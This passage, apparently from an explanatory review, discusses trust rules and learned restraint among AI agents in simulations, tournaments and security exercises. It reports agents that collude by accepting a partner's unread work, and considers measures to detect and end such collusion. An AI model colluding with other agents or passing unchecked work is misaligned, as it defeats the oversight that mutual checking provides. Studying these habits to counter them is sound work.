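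Support and harm measure how well or badly the latest round went for the agent, and a, b and c set the weight of each term. While trust is above 0.5 and conditions look stable, the agent mostly keeps to what it has learned. Otherwise it tries other actions more often.

The score can work like forgiveness. Suppose trust is 0.8, b is 0.2 and an attack counts as a harm of 1. If we ignore the other terms, one attack lowers trust to 0.6, still above the threshold, and a second lowers it to 0.4.

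Chen and colleagues tested the trust rule in a simulated tower with one agent on each of four floors. A platform carries four units of food down from the top. Each agent may take up to two units, but all four can survive if each takes one. The agents change floors at random after every round, and each earns a reward only for its own food. Agents with the trust rule succeeded more than 90% of the time, while ordinary Q-learners never cooperated reliably. When the researchers forced every agent to be greedy for 200 episodes, the success rate fell almost to zero, then recovered to above 90% after about 3,000 episodes.

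Chen and colleagues also entered the rule in a prisoner's dilemma tournament with 500-round games and the payoffs used above. It averaged more than 2.5 per round more often than any other strategy, including tit-for-tat and strategies designed to exploit its trust. That measure doesn't separate restraint from exploitation, though, since an agent that always attacks a passive opponent averages 5. They didn't test how the rule responds to a single accidental attack, so it is unclear whether it handles one better than tit-for-tat does.

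The rule doesn't track who each partner is, which helps trust survive the reshuffling of floors. But a hostile newcomer could benefit from trust that others had earned. In the tournament, the agent lost some early rounds to opponents that always attacked, then became more defensive. Chen and colleagues leave the study of groups with changing membership to future work.

Cahyono's results suggest that replacing agents one at a time and keeping the reward in place is another way to bring in newcomers. In two of the three models, the habit returned sooner with an experienced partner. The trench battalions did even better because departing soldiers explained the truce to their replacements.

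### Can the measures be aimed?

Many of these measures would weaken useful restraint as well as harmful restraint. Suppose a company's agents have learned to go easy on each other in security exercises and to avoid overloading a server they share. Wiping their memories, giving them new partners or hiding their moves could end both habits. Forgiveness, by contrast, can preserve both kinds of restraint, since it can help a cartel recover from an accidental price cut as easily as it helps two armies recover from a stray shot.

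Changing the payoff from one action is more selective. A bonus for exposing a weakness would make the security exercises more competitive without giving the agents a reason to overload the server. The platform rule that protects price-cutters similarly affects only prices. Giving attackers the same protection from retaliation would undermine a truce, so applying the rule to the wrong rivalry would be harmful.

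The channel repair is the best evidence that a measure can target a specific habit, since it ended the careless acceptance while the agents kept checking each other's work. Targeting is also easier if the unwanted habit is narrow to begin with. In a further test on ten GPT-6-Luna histories, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the full log, and the partner would lose 10 points if the agent truthfully answered "no". The agents with the habit accepted unread work in 50 of 60 verdicts, but never lied to protect their partner. They also accepted only 2 of 27 wrong answers when the partner had admitted the work might be wrong.

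Enforced rules need a reliable way to recognise the harmful kind of restraint. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list the boundary between harmful collusion and useful cooperation as an open problem. One sign used in their own system is firms changing their output in the same direction at the same time, but honest competitors would also do this if a shared supplier raised its prices. None of these experiments gave the same agents both a harmful and a useful form of restraint, so they don't show whether any measure can end the harmful form without also ending the useful one.
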